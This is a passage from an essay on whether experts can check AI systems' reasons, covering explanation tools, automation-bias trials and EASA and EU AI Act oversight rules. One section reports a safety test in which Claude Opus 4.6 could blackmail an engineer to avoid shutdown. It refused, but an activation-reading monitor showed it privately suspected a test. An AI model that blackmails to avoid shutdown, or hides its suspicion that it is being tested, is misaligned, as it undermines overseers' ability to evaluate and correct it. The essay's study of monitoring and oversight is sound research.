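A language model can also explain a different model's charts. This seems to provide what the mushroom experts lacked, an explanation of what the chart was about. Truss and colleagues tested the idea in August 2026 on 128 people recruited online. They excluded anyone with a doctorate to filter out highly specialised participants, so we can learn little from the sample about pilots or doctors at work.

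Each participant saw charts for seven models, which predicted such things as credit risk, heart attacks and faults in circuit boards. They saw every chart once on its own and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had received an image of the chart and some background on the model. The explanation covered what the model was for, how to read the chart, what it showed in this instance and what followed in practice. Participants then rated two statements from 1 to 5:

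| Statement | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both gains were statistically significant, and they were larger for people who seldom used tools for explaining AI. People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust.

These figures measure perceived understanding. Nobody asked the participants what a model would predict for a new case, or whether it relied on something it shouldn't. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have helped people understand the charts or only given them an illusion of understanding, and their results are consistent with both. Participants did not spend significantly longer on the pages with text, which could mean that the text saved them time on the charts or that they skimmed it.

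The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol are another reason for caution about the gain in trust. They required it to present the chart as a decision-support tool and to include relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text for the circuit boards mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. A reader who learned that could reasonably trust the prediction more without understanding the chart any better.

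The same text also contained a useful warning that the heatmap shows where the model detected an anomaly but not why the anomaly occurred. A sentence like that could correct readers who mistake a chart about the model for a chart about the world. But the explanation adds a second source of error, because the text may describe the chart incorrectly, and the chart may already be wrong about what drove the model. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol describes a misleading heatmap perfectly, readers will get a clear, well-written explanation that is false.

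### Putting internal activity into words

AI specialists have begun to translate a model's internal activity into text instead of relying on the model's own account. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do this. A language model represents each step of its processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One module describes the activation in English, and another reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

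In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused on ethical grounds and did not mention that the situation might be a test. But a translation of its internal activity into text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Someone who read only its written reasoning would have missed this.

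Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, noting that many techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

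Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether these tools help to explain a model's behaviour. They judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the question changes. In 26 of 30 attempts at one question, a model called Gemma gave the wrong range for the numbers that a short program could produce. The program's inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest number. These names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers' software renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

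The researchers then gave other language models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, a record of a conversation and asked whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools that read internal activity, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, but in those tests researchers had trained a hidden quirk into the model. Such a quirk may be easier to find than a fault that arises by itself.

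The translations usually mentioned both the feature of the question that mattered and the behaviour it affected. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

For the imaginary adviser, such a translation might mention an aircraft from the west, a crossing point and a turn. A controller could understand it but couldn't tell from that alone whether the adviser was sound, because a sound adviser would have to represent the same things to give the same advice.

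## What helps experts judge better?

The controller still cannot tell whether the imaginary adviser turns the western aircraft because it will arrive second or because it comes from the west. Designers could present the adviser's reasons in a form that is easier to check, and employers could teach controllers more about AI. Controllers could also test the adviser themselves or work with an AI specialist. All four probably help, but each leaves the controller relying on something only other people can check.

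### Reasons in the profession's own terms

Experts can check an explanation more easily if it consists of judgements they already make at work, as the display of relevant aircraft did for controllers watching Hawk. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, an agent built from such judgements. When Mallard predicts a conflict, it identifies the type and tries strategies from a ranked list based on controllers' reasoning. It might move both aircraft to parallel lanes, or have one climb while the other descends. Each instruction belongs to one of these manoeuvres and has a trigger, such as the aircraft being more than 5 nautical miles apart laterally. A controller can trace any instruction back to the conflict and the strategy behind it, and these reasons are faithful because Mallard uses them to choose the instruction.

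Mallard is limited to what its designers put on the list. It also needs airspace with fixed routes, each with a spare lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so that it can pick a lane instead of one of 72 possible headings. In early walkthroughs with British controllers, its behaviour appeared to match expert reasoning, but so far it has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios.

A trained network has no list of strategies to display, so someone has to translate what it does. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, use a simple stand-in for the model:

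ỹ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is an attribute the reader understands, and each w is its weight. The software picks the weights that bring ỹ as close as possible to the model's predictions. Designers can choose attributes to suit the reader, such as body mass index for a doctor, or height and body weight for a patient.

An explanation that gives each feature a single weight may not match how the model works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, 1,000 square feet of living area adds $63,000 to the price of a small house but $240,000 to that of a large one, so a single weight for living area would be wrong for both. Separate explanations for small and large houses would be more accurate, but the reader would have more to learn. In experiments with related health and air-pollution models, people understood a second model best when the explanation showed how it differed from the first,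 although this took more mental effort.

A stand-in could also hide the imaginary adviser's shortcut completely. Suppose its designers included only attributes that controllers care about, such as order of arrival and closing speed, and left out compass direction. In the training exercises, the western aircraft always arrived second, so a stand-in based on order of arrival would match every recorded turn but give the wrong reason for it.

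Experts may also find a familiar kind of reason too persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. Some of the model's answers came with a supporting citation, which doctors are used to treating as a good reason. When physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. These figures compare different answers, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

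### Teaching experts about AI

One possible remedy for experts who know little about AI is to teach them about it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Each of 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

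Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the averages include three cases with sound advice, scores on the three flawed cases probably fell by about twice as much. The doctors could also ignore ChatGPT, although about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

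The course did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. But all 44 had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. There is little evidence about students either. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that few researchers have evaluated automation bias at that stage of training.

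Older experiments on automation did vary the training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction from the automation) but not omission errors (missing a problem because the automation did not point it out). Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found the opposite pattern with a different kind of training in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who experienced the misses made fewer omission errors, but they were just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

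Training therefore seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure it covers. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. That is fair if it means training cannot eliminate the bias, but too pessimistic if it means training cannot reduce it. The harder problem is that nothing on the radar contradicts the imaginary adviser on a calm day. In the commission errors Skitka and colleagues studied, other information did contradict the automation, so the errors were detectable.

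General warnings have had some success. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples for made-up syndromes with the help of a biased AI system, and warnings made them less likely to pick up its bias. The researchers made everything fictitious so that participants could not use prior knowledge, which experts would have.

A warning about the particular case may help a busy expert more than a course taken months earlier. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure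 and the case-by-case ratings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. If those models caught ChatGPT's mistakes, the physicians could do better without learning anything about its reasons. But if all three had picked up the same misleading pattern from similar training data, the light would have been green even for a wrong answer.

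Employers can also test whether staff catch mistakes after a course, rather than assume that it worked. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. An air traffic control centre could run such a drill in its simulator by letting the western aircraft arrive first and seeing who stops the turn. The drill would work only if its designer already suspected that direction might mislead the adviser. It could also show whether controllers were losing their own skill. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. A controller who seldom solved conflicts by hand might likewise become slower to see that a turn was wrong.

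### Changing one thing at a time

A controller can test the adviser by taking a real case, changing one factor and seeing whether the decision changes.

Suppose one aircraft comes from the west and another from the south, at the same level and on tracks that cross at right angles. The controller suspects that the adviser might be choosing by direction, or by distance from the crossing point, when it should be choosing by order of arrival. In the original case, all three rules give the same turn. Two altered cases are enough to tell them apart:

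| Case | Western aircraft | Southern aircraft | Turn the later one | Turn the western one | Turn the more distant one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 miles at 480 knots, arrives in 5.5 minutes | 40 miles at 480 knots, arrives in 5 minutes | Western | Western | Western |
| Western aircraft moved closer | 36 miles at 480 knots, arrives in 4.5 minutes | Unchanged | Southern | Western | Southern |
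| Southern aircraft slowed down | As in the original | 40 miles at 400 knots, arrives in 6 minutes | Southern | Western | Western |

In every case the aircraft would pass less than 3 nautical miles apart if nobody acted, so the adviser has to turn one of them. If it turns the southern aircraft in both altered cases, it is not relying on direction or distance alone. If it turns the western one in both, the controller has good evidence that it is using a shortcut. In ordinary traffic, the controller might have to watch well over a hundred crossings to see one difference.

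A controller can design and interpret this test without knowing about neural networks, but it requires a simulator that feeds altered traffic to the adviser, and probably a specialist to set it up. The controller should also repeat the test at other angles and in other winds, because a network may follow the sound rule in one situation and the shortcut in another. A southern aircraft that flies unusually slowly for its type might also distort the network's advice for reasons unrelated to the order of arrival.

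The test also works only for cues that the controller has thought of.

### What dermatologists saw in altered images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues let software suggest the changes. They audited five models that classify a skin lesion as either melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless lookalike. Two of the models were smartphone apps for the general public.

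For each model, the team trained an image generator to make two realistic versions of a photograph, one that the model classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The training was meant to stop the generator from changing anything that did not affect the model's answer. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The team tallied these descriptions across thousands of images.

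All five models relied partly on signs that dermatologists use. The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, and darker lesions nearly always pushed a model towards melanoma. But the models also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the image was. A pinker image shifted DeepDerm's prediction towards benign, but shifted that of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards malignant.

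The researchers could check the finding about pinkness directly, because ordinary software can change an image's colour and leave everything else alone. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images, and the models' predictions moved in the directions the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. Pinkness can come from the lighting or the camera, so a patient might get a different prediction from a photograph taken in another room.

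In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, explains that signs in skin overlap and differ in texture and tone. A heatmap would probably have missed such signs for that reason, but the dermatologists could name them because they saw two whole images side by side.

Experts could not always tell from the altered images whether a sign was a sound reason for a diagnosis. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may show that a patient has had a lot of sun, which is a real risk factor, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses them. Darker surrounding skin made the models more likely to predict melanoma, most noticeably the one trained only on images of light skin. The altered images could not show whether the model was responding to skin tone or to poor lighting, though either would be a problem.

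The audit also gives a reason to be careful about preferring models that agree with experts. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other models were better at recognising melanoma.

Dermatologists in such an audit have to trust that the generator changed what affected the model's output and little else. They can also report only differences they notice and can describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the audit could therefore miss patterns unique to AI. They did not test whether knowing the results helps a dermatologist decide when to follow a model's advice.

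The method is spreading to other kinds of image. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a generator that alters images of the retina until a model's diagnosis changes, for instance by adding signs of disease to a picture of a healthy eye. Experts found the altered images realistic, which makes them easier to study but does not prove that they show everything the model uses.

### Correcting a model together

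An expert and an AI specialist can try to correct a model once people know that it relies on the wrong thing. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, did this with a network that detects disease in sugar beet. The team placed leaf discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and recorded them with a camera that captures many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. The network told healthy leaves from infected ones with 99% accuracy, although only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

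That seemed too good to be true, so the team examined the network's heatmaps. For infected samples, the network was using the agar instead of the leaf. The agar around infected leaves reflected light differently, so this cue worked in the laboratory, but it would not work in a field, where there is no agar.

A plant biologist looked at the heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The specialists turned this judgement into a mask that separated the leaf from the background in each image. They then retrained the network to make this sum as small as possible (in simplified form):

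L = errors in the answers + λ × (sensitivity to the background)²

λ sets how much the biologist's correction counts. A network that gives the right answer but relies on the agar now pays a penalty.

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

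The new heatmaps showed the network using the leaf, including the spots it had previously ignored. They are weak evidence on their own, because the retraining penalised sensitivity that shows up in this kind of heatmap, and the network might have learned to use the background in a way the heatmap doesn't show. The tests with a replaced background are more convincing because they check the network's answers. Before the correction, one of these replacements reduced its accuracy to chance. Afterwards its accuracy still fell by 8 to 13 points, either because it still used the agar a little or because the images were artificial.

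The correction worked less well on a second network, which used ordinary colour images. That network still relied partly on the background under every setting the team tried.

The biologist could tell the specialists that agar is irrelevant to the disease without knowing how to retrain a network, and the specialists could retrain it once they knew which parts of the image were relevant. This division of labour suits the problem well, but it was unusually easy here because one rule covered every image and the misleading cue occupied its own part of the picture. A controller might say that direction matters only when an agreement with a neighbouring sector makes it relevant, and a specialist could not express that by masking part of a radar screen.

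Schramowski and colleagues say their method requires faithful explanations and faithful corrections from the expert. They add that even scientists do not always know the right reasons. An expert who confidently corrected a sound model could make it worse.

Experts may also no longer need to mark every image, since the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison needed no such labels. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which of the patterns a model has learned are misleading.

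Schramowski and colleagues also showed 106 people a simulated AI system learning to sort images of nine black or white squares. Participants trusted the system less if its explanations settled on the wrong squares, even when its answers were correct. This result is more hopeful than the Michigan trial's, but these participants already knew the correct rule, and each explanation was just two red dots.

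### Should experts have to judge reasons at all?

Some researchers would not ask experts to judge an AI system's reasons at all. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions to doctors or patients. They would rely instead on thorough validation, which means testing a system on cases it has not seen, including cases from other places. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective.

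The trials of heatmaps support this argument's objection to explanations. Validation is also less work for a busy expert, who would only need to know whether the system had passed tests in conditions like the present ones. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explanations of single decisions. They see more use for explanations of how a system works in general, which is closer to what the dermatology audit provides.

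The main objection to validation is that it covers only the conditions someone thought to test. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a recent review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, whose choice of view or pressure on the probe could change the image the model received. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but a test on carefully selected stored images could not have revealed this variation between operators.

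Testing a model at several hospitals helps experts judge it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites work by Zech and colleagues in which models for detecting pneumonia performed differently on data from different hospitals. But nobody will test every combination of conditions, since just ten yes-or-no conditions, such as a strong wind or a closed route, make 1,024 combinations.

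Mallard avoids part of this problem by testing every plan before acting on it. It simulates the traffic with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes of lost communication, and rejects any plan that fails to keep the aircraft apart. If the imaginary adviser had such a check, its bad reason for turning the western aircraft would matter much less, because the simulation would usually catch a dangerous turn. The controller would then have to trust the simulation, including its designers' choice of winds.

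The dermatology audit suggests how validating a model and understanding its reasons can support each other. All five models did poorly on images that none of them had seen in training. That test exposed the weakness without any explanation of the models' reasons, but it could not show whether darker skin, rarer diseases or something else caused it. The altered images then pointed to lighting and colour, which gives developers specific conditions to test next.

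Domain experts can help choose those conditions without seeing an explanation. Controllers know that a strong westerly wind can bring the western aircraft in first. Hearing this would give a specialist a reason to test the adviser on such traffic, even if nobody yet suspected it of relying on direction.

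## What do regulators ask of the person who oversees the system?

Controllers on shift can't run experiments on an AI adviser, so it matters who has to check for bad reasons behind its advice before the system enters service. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, is drafting rules on this, and the EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI in many fields.

### One explanation for engineers, another for the cockpit

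EASA's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning at two levels. At Level 1, AI assists people, who make every decision and carry it out. At Level 2, AI can also choose and carry out actions, but a person watches and can override it. The imaginary adviser is at Level 1, since the controller decides on each turn and gives the instruction.

The guidance separates two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operation explainability is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities that certify it, and the maintenance staff and accident investigators who examine what it did. Operational explainability is for the people who use it, such as pilots and controllers. The two are separated partly because details of a model's inner workings could help a developer but would mean little to a pilot.

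Engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations to establish how inputs cause outputs, find the model's limits, and detect bias and errors. Explanations for pilots and controllers should help them trust the system, anticipate what it will do and understand its decisions. Finding out that the adviser chooses by compass direction is therefore mainly a job for engineers and certifiers.

EASA expects the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for the system, to document methods that can reveal remaining bias and unintended behaviour. Its examples for image models include saliency maps, which can mislead even readers with AI training. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects methods to improve. It also concedes that a sound development process may not make a neural network transparent enough.

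The applicant has to provide recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. A recording would show that the adviser turned the western aircraft, but not why. A specialist could, however, replay the case with the direction changed and see whether the turn changed too.

The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and users should hear about unsafe conditions in time to act. This could protect a controller who knows nothing about the adviser's reasons. If the training exercises contained only light winds, the monitor could raise an alert when a strong westerly began. But the western aircraft might also arrive first because it entered the sector earlier. Its speed, its position and the wind would each be normal, and only the combination would be new. EASA asks for checks on the distribution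 of inputs as well as their range, so a good monitor might detect the new combination, but one that checked each input separately would not.

### What pilots and controllers should see, and when

An operational explanation should be clear, and users should be able to judge from it whether a decision is appropriate. EASA gives six examples of what it might contain. For the imaginary adviser, they could look like this:

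| Content | What the adviser might show | Could it expose the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Let the other aircraft climb | No |
| Assumptions and context of training | The traffic and winds in the exercises | Yes, if it mentions that the western aircraft always arrived second |
| Usual way of reasoning | The steps taken, or the weight of each factor | Yes, if it is faithful |
| Elements of the situation | The two aircraft and their tracks | No |
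| Trade-offs | Safety against delay | No |
| Sources of data | Radar and wind forecast | No |

The context of training may be the most useful item, because a controller can understand it without knowing how the model works. But it would be long if the designers listed every regularity in the exercises, and they might not have noticed the one that matters.

How much detail an explanation should give depends on the task, the time available, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. EASA reasons that a long explanation is useless to someone with no time to read it, while a very short one may confuse the user. Users should be able to adjust the level of detail where the system allows it.

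This matches what controllers have asked for, but two of the criteria could work against oversight. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail. Trust will be highest after a long run of good turns, which is also when a shortcut is hardest to notice. EASA also suggests that experienced users need less detail than novices. An experienced controller may well need fewer words to understand a turn, but can't learn from experience with traffic what the adviser learned in training.

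On timing, the guidance distinguishes four stages:

- Before the operation, training teaches users how the system works.
- Before an action that affects the operation, such as lowering the landing gear, the system should inform the crew.
- During the action, it can explain decisions with longer-term effects.
- Afterwards, it can give explanations that the user had no time for, or that the user requests.

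EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for the knowledge that users gain in training and draw on to work out for themselves why the system did something. Relying on this knowledge is sensible if they have learned how this particular system behaves. Otherwise they may fill the gaps with their own professional reasoning, as the mushroom experts did.

The objective on validity comes closest to requiring faithful explanations. In a single sentence, EASA asks the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but it suggests no way of showing this. *Validity* could mean that the explanation is faithful, or only that it is plausible.

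*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the guidance to AI agents in a digital twin, a simulated copy of British en route airspace. According to the paper, validity "naturally comes from human-in-the-loop assessments of planning competencies". Controllers can judge whether a displayed plan is good. But if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, this approach relies on controllers for a check that can only be done by experimenting on the agent.

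### From guidance to rules

EASA's guidance is not binding. The agency took its first step towards detailed rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

On human factors, EASA said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that explanations and human-centred design should ensure operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation website, one specification covers operational explainability, a shared understanding of the situation, the division of tasks between human and AI, and error handling. These aims retain much of the 2024 guidance.

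The proposal also addresses expertise in the industry and at the authorities, but specific training rules for pilots and controllers are left for later. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists the regulations on aircrew and controller licensing among those EASA intends to amend. A second NPA is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation law. Until then, the 2024 guidance gives the best idea of what EASA has in mind. It recommends training users, instructors and examiners in basic AI concepts, what the system can do, human factors and explainability, and it recommends that licences take account of AI.

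The public could comment on the first proposal until 10 February 2026, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list a second one among its recent work.

Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, at which AI acts with little or no human involvement. According to 120magl, the NPA covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, so the first set of rules would not cover agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as the drone and the fighter described earlier.

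*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, reports that the draft keeps the two kinds of explainability and, for Level 3, also describes an independent technical system that could take over a human overseer's work. Such a system would not need explanations in a pilot's language, but someone would still have to verify that it detects the right things.

### What the AI Act requires

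The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. A deployer is normally an organisation, such as a hospital.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital could partly meet this by employing an AI specialist. Article 14 is more demanding of the individual doctor. The provider has to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Remaining aware of the bias is a weaker standard than resisting it, which even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan did not fully manage.

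Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act doesn't specify what an overseer has to know. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that may fill in some of the detail.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies beyond high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI for their work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The amendment took effect in July 2026 after negotiations with Parliament and the member states, so employers should check its final wording rather than rely on the proposal or on older summaries,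 such as Halldale's statement that Article 4 requires sufficient AI literacy.

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

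For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. The amendment does not extend to Article 26, which is in another section of the Act. EASA's own rules on training and licensing controllers will therefore have to cover much of what Article 26 covers elsewhere.

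### Do the rules expect too much of experts?

Some of these duties depend on an expert being able to spot a bad reason once an explanation is available, while others require developers, assessors or employers to act first:

| Duty | Who has to find the bad reason? |
|---|---|
| EASA: users can assess a decision from its explanation | The pilot or controller, if the decision itself looks good |
| Article 14: overseers detect anomalies and interpret output correctly | The overseer, with tools from the provider |
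| EASA: methods to reveal bias and unintended behaviour | The developer, with the certifying authority checking |
| Article 10: suitable training data, examined for bias | The provider |
| EASA: alerts when conditions are outside the design limits | Nobody, if the alert comes in time |
| Article 26: competent and trained overseers | Unclear, because it depends on what the training covers |

The evidence is weakest for the first two. In the Michigan trial, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased models, even when the highlighted area was plainly wrong. EASA's objective is easier to defend if it only requires users to judge whether a turn is appropriate. An explanation can then help by showing which aircraft the system considered, as it did for the controllers who watched Hawk. But EASA also suggests that explanations might include the weight of each factor, which invites users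 to judge the reasoning as well.

EASA argues for giving users explanations anyway, because as AI takes over more decisions, pilots and controllers will lose track of the logic behind those decisions and find it harder to work with the system. They also have to act before an engineer could investigate. The AI Act similarly treats human oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Someone who catches only some of these risks is still useful, provided nobody counts on the overseer to catch the rest.

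*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint position paper by European and international pilots' associations, also calls for explainable systems, trust that matches a system's reliability, and training that preserves core skills. The European association told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It wants systems' workings to be open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure, which would mostly help investigators rather than pilots in flight.

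The case for putting the main burden on developers is stronger, because they have the training data, the time, and the ability to run experiments on the model. EASA considers explainability impractical unless there is already good evidence that the model performs as intended. In its 2026 paper, EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

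Developers can miss a shortcut too, so it helps if controllers tell them which conditions to test. The 2024 guidance partly provides for this by calling for applicants to document how they collected users' input and took it into account during development. A controller could do more good by giving that input than by studying the adviser's explanations later.

In one objective, EASA asks applicants to ensure that a system "bears no risk" of creating overreliance. This is unrealistic for any applicant. No experiment on pilots, controllers or doctors suggests that designers can achieve it, whatever explanation they provide. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025, shows the topic moving from ethics to human factors, where designers could at least measure how often users follow wrong advice.

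EASA's more realistic protection limits the damage if developers and users both miss a fault. When evidence about the model or its explanations is incomplete, EASA expects applicants to consider an extra safety layer, such as a conventional backup that monitors the AI's output and takes over if necessary. For now, it also intends to accept machine learning only in parts of a system whose failure would not have the most serious consequences.
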